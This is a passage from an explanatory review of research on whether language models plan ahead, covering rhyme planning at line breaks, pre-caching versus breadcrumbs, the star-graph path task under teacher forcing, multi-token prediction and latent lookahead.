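They also found that a second, much smaller model, Gemma2 9B, can be steered at the line break. Two of its attention heads read from both the last word and the line break throughout the second line, but they affect the next word mainly at a few points, usually towards the end of the line. In four couplets, replacing the outputs of just these heads reproduced 59% to 93% of steering's effect on the next token. A feature for words that rhyme with "night" was active at the break after the first line but not after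 the second, when no rhyme was due. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B wasn't active at the line break.

Neither size nor tokeniser alone can explain these differences. Gemma2 9B can be steered at the line break, but the far larger Llama-3.1-70B can't. Gemma's tokeniser separates the comma from the line break, while the other two families' tokenisers combine them, but the smaller Gemma-3 models share Gemma's tokeniser and don't use the line break. Nobody has yet identified the cause.

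### A replication that changed its conclusion

Jacopin (2026) originally reported in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* that the position test on Claude 3.5 Haiku had replicated in two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In one prompt, the third line of a poem ended in "about" and the fourth broke off after "And found a hidden passage". At each token in turn, Jacopin subtracted features for words like "out" and added one for "around". The probability of "around" stayed near 0.00000005 for interventions at every token except the last, where it jumped to 0.457.

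But the last token came right before the missing rhyme word, whereas the effective position in Claude was a whole line earlier. In a July 2026 correction to the paper, Jacopin withdrew the claim that the two positions correspond and reported that later experiments found no causal effect at the line break in these models.

Jacopin's *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) describes those experiments, on four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. The single peak was partly an effect of the method. Randomly chosen features also had their strongest effect at the final token, though that effect was much weaker. A change there acts directly on the next word, while an earlier change must first pass through attention. A peak next to the output is therefore weak evidence of when a model chose its rhyme.

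A prompt that stops just before the rhyme also gives the model nothing to plan. Jacopin therefore cut the poems off at the line break, steered the models there, and let three of them write the whole last line. In one set of 720 lines from Gemma 2 2B, the injected word became the first word of the line 703 times, but the rhyme didn't change. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out." Claude, by contrast, had put "green" at the end of the line.

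The difference could come from the models' size or from how the features were chosen. Lindsey and colleagues traced a finished rhyme back to the features that had helped produce it. Jacopin had no tool to do this with these transcoders and instead searched for features that raise the logit of a rhyming word. Features found this way are good at making a model say a word immediately, but they may not be the ones that would represent a plan.

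Activation patching avoids the problem because it needs no features. Jacopin took pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line and replaced the model's entire state at the line break, in every layer, with the state from the other poem. Gemma 2 2B wrote the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without patching, a difference that could easily be chance. The two states differed, so the line break contained some information about the preceding word, but the model didn't use it for the rhyme.

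The experiment could have detected a switch in as few as about 1.4% of lines, so it rules out an effect close in size to the one in Claude. However, it tested only seven pairings of prompts on one model, which wrote the expected rhyme in less than a third of lines even without interference. Jacopin says the planning result was "not recovered" in small models and doesn't claim to have refuted it.

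### Why the conclusions differ

The table lists the main interventions.

| Study | Model | Position | Method | Backward planning | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Line break | Suppressing and injecting features | Yes, earlier words changed to suit the new ending | One couplet in detail, 25 poems for injection |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B to 32B | Last word, or line break in a few models | Steering with average differences | Yes, by the regeneration test | 20 test lines per rhyme family, 50 samples each |
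| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | End of the first line | Suppressing and strengthening features | Little | Successful rhymes from 985 first lines |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6B to 70B | Last word and line break | Activation patching | Not tested; the line break controls the ending only in Gemma-3-27B | 5 prompt pairs, 20 samples each |
| Jacopin | Three models, 0.6B to 2.6B | Line break | Adding and subtracting feature directions | None found | 8,640 lines over all conditions |
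| Jacopin | Gemma 2 2B | Line break | Activation patching | None found | 7 prompt pairings, 1,260 lines per condition |

Much of the disagreement comes from where researchers steer the model. Steering at the last word of the first line can change the rhyme even if the model makes no plan. Such a model writes the second line word by word, and near the end its attention heads retrieve the sound of the first line's last word. If that word is "brick" and someone steers its hidden state to resemble the state at "pain", the heads retrieve "-ain" and the second line ends in "rain".

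Steering the last word is much like editing the prompt. If a user replaced "brick" with "pain" in the first line, the second line would end differently, but that wouldn't be evidence of planning. Steering may likewise change how the model represents the first line. This can also change the middle of the second line, since a model that represents the first line as being about pain may go on to write about pain. The traced path in Qwen-3 is close to this imaginary model, so success at the last word is weak support for a universal planning mechanism. The regeneration test is better support, though the doubt about shared subjects still applies.

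The line break is a stricter place to test. Its token is the same in every couplet, so any information about the rhyme in its hidden state must have come from earlier positions through attention. Intervening there also leaves the last word of the first line untouched. If the ending of the second line still changes, later positions must be using something the model stored at the line break.

The model might still have stored only a sound. The five heads in Gemma-3-27B copy information about the last word, and a copy of "-ight" could guide the ending even if the model hadn't chosen between "night" and "light". Patching from "fright" to "fear" changes both the sound and any word the model had chosen, so the result can't show which one it stored. The "rabbit" and "habit" features in Claude are stronger evidence of a chosen word, since the two words rhyme but led to different sentences.

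A negative result at the line break doesn't rule out planning elsewhere. A model might keep candidate words in the upper layers at the last word itself, where patching only the line break would miss them. It might also choose a rhyme after the first few words of the second line, as the features for "in the night" suggest. The results for Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B therefore count against a plan stored at the line break, but they don't show that these models improvise until the last word.

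An experimenter can test whether a model has planned a specific word or only a rhyme sound by steering it between two words that rhyme. Maar and colleagues tried this at the line break, using first lines that strongly suggested either "night" or "light". They steered the couplet that begins "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight" and sampled 500 second lines. Steering changed the probability of a given ending by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3 27B, less than when they steered between rhyme families. They suggest that planning for a specific word may develop in larger models. The documented test used a single couplet and vectors calculated from a handful of lines, so the weak effect could also come from poor vectors.

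## How training encourages or discourages planning

The tests on articles and rhymes found planning in some models but not in others. Training may be part of the reason, because pretraining scores a model only on its prediction of the next token. This objective rewards some preparation for later tokens, but on certain tasks it fails to teach a model to look ahead.

### How a later error changes an earlier hidden state

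During training, the program traces each loss back through the network. Because attention reads earlier positions, the loss on one token also reaches the hidden states of the tokens before it. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, split the training signal that passes through position i into two parts:

$$\nabla_i \ell_i + \sum_{j>i} \nabla_i \ell_j$$

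Here ℓ_i is the model's loss when it predicts the token right after position i, ℓ_j is its loss at a later position, and ∇_i stands for the effect of the computation at position i. The single term trains the model to predict the next token, while the sum trains it to store information that later positions can use.

In the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", the model predicts "an" at "is" and "accountant" at "an". If information stored at "is" raises the later probability of "accountant" from 0.25 to 0.5, the loss on "accountant" falls by 0.69. Training minimises the sum of the losses on all tokens, so it favours storing this information even if doing so doesn't help predict "an", or makes that prediction slightly worse.

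### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

A hidden state can contain information useful for later tokens even if the model sacrificed nothing in predicting the next one. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two explanations for why this information is there. In pre-caching, the model computes something at one position that is useful only later. In the breadcrumbs explanation, the model computes what helps it predict the next token, and the same information also helps at later positions.

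Breadcrumbs can still be part of a plan. A representation of "accountant" at the word "is" counts as a breadcrumb because it helps the model choose "an" as the next word, but it can also meet both conditions for planning. A representation of "rabbit" at the line break probably does little to help predict the next word, "His", so training would have to reinforce it through the losses on later tokens. Evidence for breadcrumbs therefore counts against plans that have no immediate use, but not against all planning.

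To separate the two explanations, Wu and colleagues trained models in a way they call myopic training, where gradients from the loss on later tokens don't flow back into earlier hidden states. The model still reads those states through attention, but it isn't trained to compute them in a way that helps later predictions. The difference in loss between a myopic model and an ordinary one measures how much pre-caching helps.

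The first experiment uses a task that requires preparation. The model reads a series of random numbers. At most positions it only has to repeat the current number, but with probability p it has to add up sin(10x) for the previous ten numbers. A two-layer network can do this well if it calculates each sine when the number arrives and adds them up later. Without preparation, it has to calculate all ten sines at once in its second layer.

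At p = 0.3, the ordinary model had a loss of 0.003 and the myopic model had a loss of 1.03. Always answering zero gives a loss of 1.26. The ordinary model computed the sines in advance even at p = 0.01, when about 90% of them are never needed, and its loss was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model. Training can evidently reward work that is useful only later and only occasionally. However, the sines are of numbers the model has already read, so computing them early isn't planning a later output.

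On ordinary text the benefit was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens. The ordinary model reached a loss of 3.28 and the myopic one 3.40, so the myopic model gave the true token about 11% less probability at a typical position. A model with no access to earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept 94% of the benefit of reading the earlier text without being trained to prepare for later tokens.

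Preparing for later tokens also did little harm to the ordinary model's next-token predictions. Wu and colleagues trained a second model to predict only the next token and gave it the ordinary model's hidden states for the earlier text. The second model's loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's.

Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and the gap grew with size from 70 million parameters upwards. This fits the finding that planning increases with size in Qwen-3, but the evidence is weaker than for GPT-2 because the Pythia models had already had ordinary pretraining before they were trained further with or without the cut. Part of the gap may therefore come from the cut disrupting mechanisms that the larger models already had.

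### Later tests of pre-caching

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) adds a third explanation, called circuit sharing. Every position uses the same parameters, so a computation learned because it helps at one position also runs at positions where it doesn't help. The researchers tracked this in a model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model also represented squares that had no effect on the next legal move, though less accurately than other squares. Circuit sharing and pre-caching contributed to those representations, but the direct signal from the next move did not measurably do so.

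Rofin and colleagues also trained tiny language models on children's stories. Ordinary training reached a loss of 2.53 and myopic training 3.29, a gap six times as large as the one for GPT-2. The two experiments used different models and texts, and their myopic training also differed. In the GPT-2 experiment, losses at later positions could still adjust the parameters that produce the keys and values of earlier tokens. Rofin and colleagues blocked this as well, so their myopic models may have done worse partly because they had a poorer signal for learning to use attention.

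These models learned grammar with little pre-caching. The losses on later tokens contributed much less than the direct signal to features for parts of speech and sentence structure. They contributed more to a feature that tracks a passage's position in the story.

Retraining a larger model, Gemma 2 2B, would have been too expensive, so Rofin and colleagues switched off its features one at a time and compared the change in the next prediction with the change in later ones. They then trained a simple map to predict tokens up to five places further ahead from a hidden state. Features that mostly affected later predictions contributed less to the map's predictions than features that mostly affected the next one. Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence that the ability to predict later tokens comes from breadcrumbs, features that help predict the next token and also happen to help with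 later ones.

The result is good evidence about average text, but a plan that forms only in special places, such as the end of a line of verse, would hardly affect the average. Jacopin also found no rhyme stored at the line break in this model, so there may have been little planning to detect.

Monea and colleagues tested whether preparing for later tokens and predicting the next one compete for space in the same hidden state. They inserted an extra position after every token. The model makes its prediction at the extra position, which only nearby later tokens can read, so the original position is free to store information for later use. This lowered the loss at all five model sizes tested, by 0.042 at 53 million parameters and by 0.068 at 1.7 billion.

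Most of that growth with size comes from the extra computation. Separating the jobs lowered the loss by about 0.02 at every size, compared with a control model that had the same extra positions but used them for both jobs. The competition therefore seems real but small in models of this kind. Monea and colleagues didn't test whether the separated models plan words or rhymes better.

The largest model in any of these experiments has 2.8 billion parameters. Gemma-3-27B, the open model that most clearly stores a rhyme at the line break, is about ten times that size.

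### Do errors compound exponentially?

A well-known argument against next-token prediction concerns generation rather than training. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, credit it to the computer scientist Yann LeCun, among others. If a model has a probability ε of making an error at each token, the probability that an answer of n tokens contains no error is

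$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If each token has an independent 1% chance of being wrong (ε = 0.01), a 200-token answer is free of errors about 13% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer about once in 23,000 attempts.

The calculation assumes that every token has the same, independent chance of error. Real errors are less evenly spread. If only 10 of the 200 tokens involve a difficult choice, each with a 1% chance of error, and the rest are practically certain to be right, the whole answer is right about 90% of the time. Errors can also cluster, because one wrong token makes the text after it less reliable.

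The argument also assumes that a single wrong token ruins the answer. Many sentences have several acceptable wordings, and a model that writes out its reasoning can notice a mistake and correct it. If it repaired nine out of ten errors, the rate of lasting errors would fall from 1% to 0.1% per token, and 82% of 200-token answers would be correct. Corrêa and colleagues found that frontier models now write valid plans of more than 200 steps. Such plans would be very unlikely if every token carried a 1% chance of fatal error.

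Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that teacher forcing, in which the model always sees the true earlier tokens during training, can prevent a model from learning to predict the next token correctly. This differs from the objection about compounding errors, which shows only that a model may fail to carry out a plan. Such a model might still predict each next token very accurately, and a program that checked the output and backtracked could then recover the right answer.

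### The path-finding task

Their example is a network shaped like a star, with several arms leading out from a central point. The model receives the connections in random order, the start and the goal, and has to write the path. Here is a small case with two arms:

- **Connections:** 1→8, 7→3, 9→4, 7→5, 3→9, 5→1
- **Start and goal:** 7 and 4
- **Answer:** 7, 3, 9, 4

The only difficult choice is the step from 7, which leads to both 3 and 5. A person can make it correctly by working backwards from the goal, 4. Only 9 leads to 4, and only 3 leads to 9, so the step from 7 must be to 3.

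Teacher forcing allows an easier method for the rest of the path. When the model predicts 9, its input already includes the correct 3 from the answer, and the list contains only one connection from 3. The model can copy that connection's endpoint without using the goal. The same method gives 4 after 9. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this a Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its trainer.

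A model that learns only this shortcut has to guess the first step. Its loss is 0.69 on that step and almost zero on the other two, for an average of 0.23. The later steps might have taught the model to trace the path back from the goal, but because the shortcut makes their loss almost zero, they produce almost no gradient for earlier hidden states.

The loss on the first step remains, but it is hard to learn from. The model has to combine several backward steps, and if any is wrong, the result is no better than a guess. With ten possible operations at each step, three steps give 1,000 combinations and ten steps give ten billion. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that, under their assumptions, the time needed to learn from the first step alone grows exponentially with the length of the path.

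The researchers trained three kinds of model on 200,000 networks each: a small transformer, a pretrained GPT-2, and Mamba, which is not a transformer. All three learned the training examples perfectly. On new networks of the same shape, the models found the right path about as often as if they had picked an arm at random, for example 20% of the time with five arms. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

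Two changes to training support this explanation. When Bachmann and Nagarajan reversed the answers, so that the models wrote 4, 9, 3, 7, even models trained from scratch solved the task. The networks were the same, but each step now had only one possible continuation. Separately, they replaced the revealed answer with dummy symbols, so the models had to predict the whole path from the list of connections. This worked for some of the easier networks, and the models learned the steps nearest the goal first, but in most cases the models failed to learn even the training examples.

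*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that the failure occurs even with two arms and a path length of five. It counts the partial success with dummy symbols as further evidence against teacher forcing. *Looking beyond the next token* connects the failure to compounding errors. A model that never learned the first step is likely to get it wrong and then has to continue from its own mistake.

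Ordinary next-token training can still produce lookahead on some path-finding problems. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained one model to predict the next token and another to predict several tokens. On the longer paths they tested, the hidden states of both models shared a good deal of information with later steps.

Ordinary language may also leave more of the training signal intact. After "She works as an", the earlier example gave "accountant" a probability of only 0.6, so the model can still learn something about the preceding words from the loss on the noun. In the star, the first correct step makes everything after it certain. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture, but didn't test, that models trained on novels could fail in the same way, learning to resolve a conflict from the text so far but not to prepare the backstory that the resolution needs.

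### Training on several tokens at once

If seeing the answer too early is the problem, one remedy is to make the model predict further ahead. In multi-token prediction, the model has to predict the next K tokens from each position:

$$L = -\sum_t \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(x_{t+k} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

In the star graph, a model trained to predict three tokens at once (K = 3) has to predict 3, 9 and 4 while the answer still contains only 7, so it can't use the shortcut of looking up each number from the one before it.

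In Meta's 2024 design, each extra token has its own small output network, or head, on top of the shared model, and the heads predict their tokens separately. If "red car" has probability 0.6 and "blue boat" 0.4, separate heads would give "red" 0.6 and "boat" 0.4, and a program that sampled from both at once would write "red boat" 24% of the time. DeepSeek trained its V3 model to predict one token beyond the next, and the model avoids this problem by predicting the extra token in sequence.

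Prediction heads for later tokens can make a model faster without making it plan better, because a program can use their guesses as drafts for speculative decoding. Google's phone model, for instance, got faster while its own parameters stayed frozen. A fair test of planning therefore compares answers written one token at a time.

Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues (2026) ran such a comparison in *LightMTP*, on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. In their own method, a small head predicts the model's hidden states several positions later, rather than the later tokens. They discard the head after training, so the finished model runs at its usual speed.

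The planning test was Countdown, a game in which the player combines four numbers to reach a target. With 2, 3, 5 and 7, a player can reach 41 by calculating 5 × 7 = 35, then 2 × 3 = 6, then 35 + 6 = 41. Starting with 2 + 3 = 5 is correct arithmetic but makes the target unreachable. The table shows each method's best result on targets left out of training and an average score on 22 general language tests. The general scores come from models of about 1.5 billion parameters that used a four-token lookahead.

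| Training objective | Countdown | General tests |
|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 46.4% | 40.4 |
| Meta's design, a full layer per extra token | 58.1% | 39.3 |
| Meta's design, a simple head per extra token | 58.9% | 39.9 |
| DeepSeek's design | 55.4% | 35.8 |
| LightMTP, one later hidden state | 56.7% | 40.1 |

The gains on Countdown are much larger than the variation between training runs. The models trained to look ahead also more often wrote equations that left the target number reachable, so they were choosing better first steps, not just making fewer arithmetic mistakes. This is among the clearest evidence that a training objective can improve planning that a model doesn't write out.

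The benefit didn't carry over to the GSM8K mathematics problems, where LightMTP's lead of about two points is no larger than the differences between runs, and both of Meta's designs scored slightly below ordinary training. Czinczoll and colleagues also found that training that made later tokens easier to read from the hidden states tended to worsen next-token predictions. They cite Meta's finding that multi-token prediction harms models with fewer than about 3 billion parameters, so the trade-off may be better in larger models.

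### Apple's latent lookahead

A model can also use extra computation to look ahead before it writes. In March 2026, researchers at Apple proposed a method for this called latent lookahead. *Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a Sudoku in which the first empty cell could be 1 or 3. A later cell can only be 3, so the first must be 1.

The method works as follows.

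1. At a chosen position, the model takes its last hidden state and feeds it back as the next input, in place of a sampled token.
2. It repeats this for a fixed number of steps. Training teaches each of the resulting hidden states to predict the token at the corresponding place in the answer.
3. These hidden states can attend to one another in both directions, so a conclusion about a later cell can change the prediction for an earlier one.
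4. The model then writes the next visible token, using the revised state for that place.

Noci and colleagues trained small two-layer transformers from scratch. As a control, they gave some models the same number of extra "pause" tokens, which add computation but no training to look ahead.

| Task | Next token only | Pause tokens | Latent lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 Sudoku | 78.0% | 86.0% | 93.5% |
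| 9×9 Sudoku | 12.5% | 12.5% | 35.5% |
| ProsQA (finding connections in a network) | 80.5% | 82.5% | 91.8% |
| Maze | 18.5% | 19.5% | 21.5% |

The maze result could easily be chance, since the test set had only about 200 mazes. The Sudoku gains are too large to be chance, and a deeper network didn't match them. An ordinary transformer with 32 layers solved 80% of the small puzzles, while a two-layer model with 15 rounds of lookahead solved 89% with roughly the same computation. When Noci and colleagues kept the repeated computation but trained only its final state, the model still beat ordinary training but did worse than the full method. Extra computation and training on later tokens therefore both contributed.

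This kind of lookahead makes a model slower. For a 9×9 Sudoku, the model ran 70 extra steps, one after another, before writing its answer. Reading several answer tokens from the hidden states at once could have saved time, but it lowered accuracy in tests on the small puzzles.

Latent lookahead did little for models that had already been through ordinary pretraining. On GSM8K, OLMo-2-1B scored 38.0% after normal fine-tuning and 39.0% or 37.9% with latent lookahead, depending on the number of steps. Qwen2.5-0.5B rose from 46.3% to at most 47.0% on GSM8K and didn't improve on Sudoku. Noci and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may already look ahead implicitly. They also say that such models seem to struggle to learn the new method, which would explain the results even if the models don't already look ahead.

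### Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers

Reinforcement learning removes one condition for the shortcut, because the model continues from its own tokens and is not given the correct answer while writing. In the star graph with two arms, a model that guesses the first step is rewarded half the time, and training makes that first step more likely whenever the path reaches the goal.

But this reward adds little information to the loss on the first step. Both indicate whether the chosen arm was right, and neither indicates how to trace the path backwards. The optimum for reinforcement learning doesn't establish whether the model would learn the task either, because it assumes that the model can learn whatever is rewarded, and learning is the obstacle here.

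Written reasoning could help. When the model writes "4, 9, 3" before its answer, each backward step is easy, and the attempt earns the reward every time instead of half the time. If the model already does this often enough, training would make it more common. The model would then write out an explicit plan, but it wouldn't necessarily plan better in its hidden states.

This is an inference from how the reward works, and the experiments on the star don't test it. Evidence about implicit plans is also indirect. Maar and colleagues found that post-trained models generally did better on their rhyme test, but post-training also includes example answers, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of rewards.

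### Explanations for patchy planning

Researchers have tested several possible reasons why models plan only in some cases, but mostly on small models or artificial tasks. None of these explanations accounts for the mixed results on rhymes without a further step.

| Explanation | What experiments support | What remains conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing lets a model learn a shortcut | Star-shaped networks | That the same happens with stories or verse |
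| Breadcrumbs are enough for most text | GPT-2, and Gemma 2 2B less directly | That this holds for large chat models |
| Preparation competes with the next prediction | A small effect, up to 1.7 billion parameters | That it limits plans for particular words |
| One pass allows too little computation | Small models on Sudoku | That it prevents planning a rhyme |
| Pretrained models already look ahead | No direct test | That this is why latent lookahead adds little to them |

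A more direct experiment would train two copies of a model on the same text, one with the backward signal cut, and then replace the hidden states at the line break in both. If the stored rhyme depends on pre-caching, the replacement should change the ending only in the copy trained normally. The models would have to be large enough to store a rhyme at the line break.
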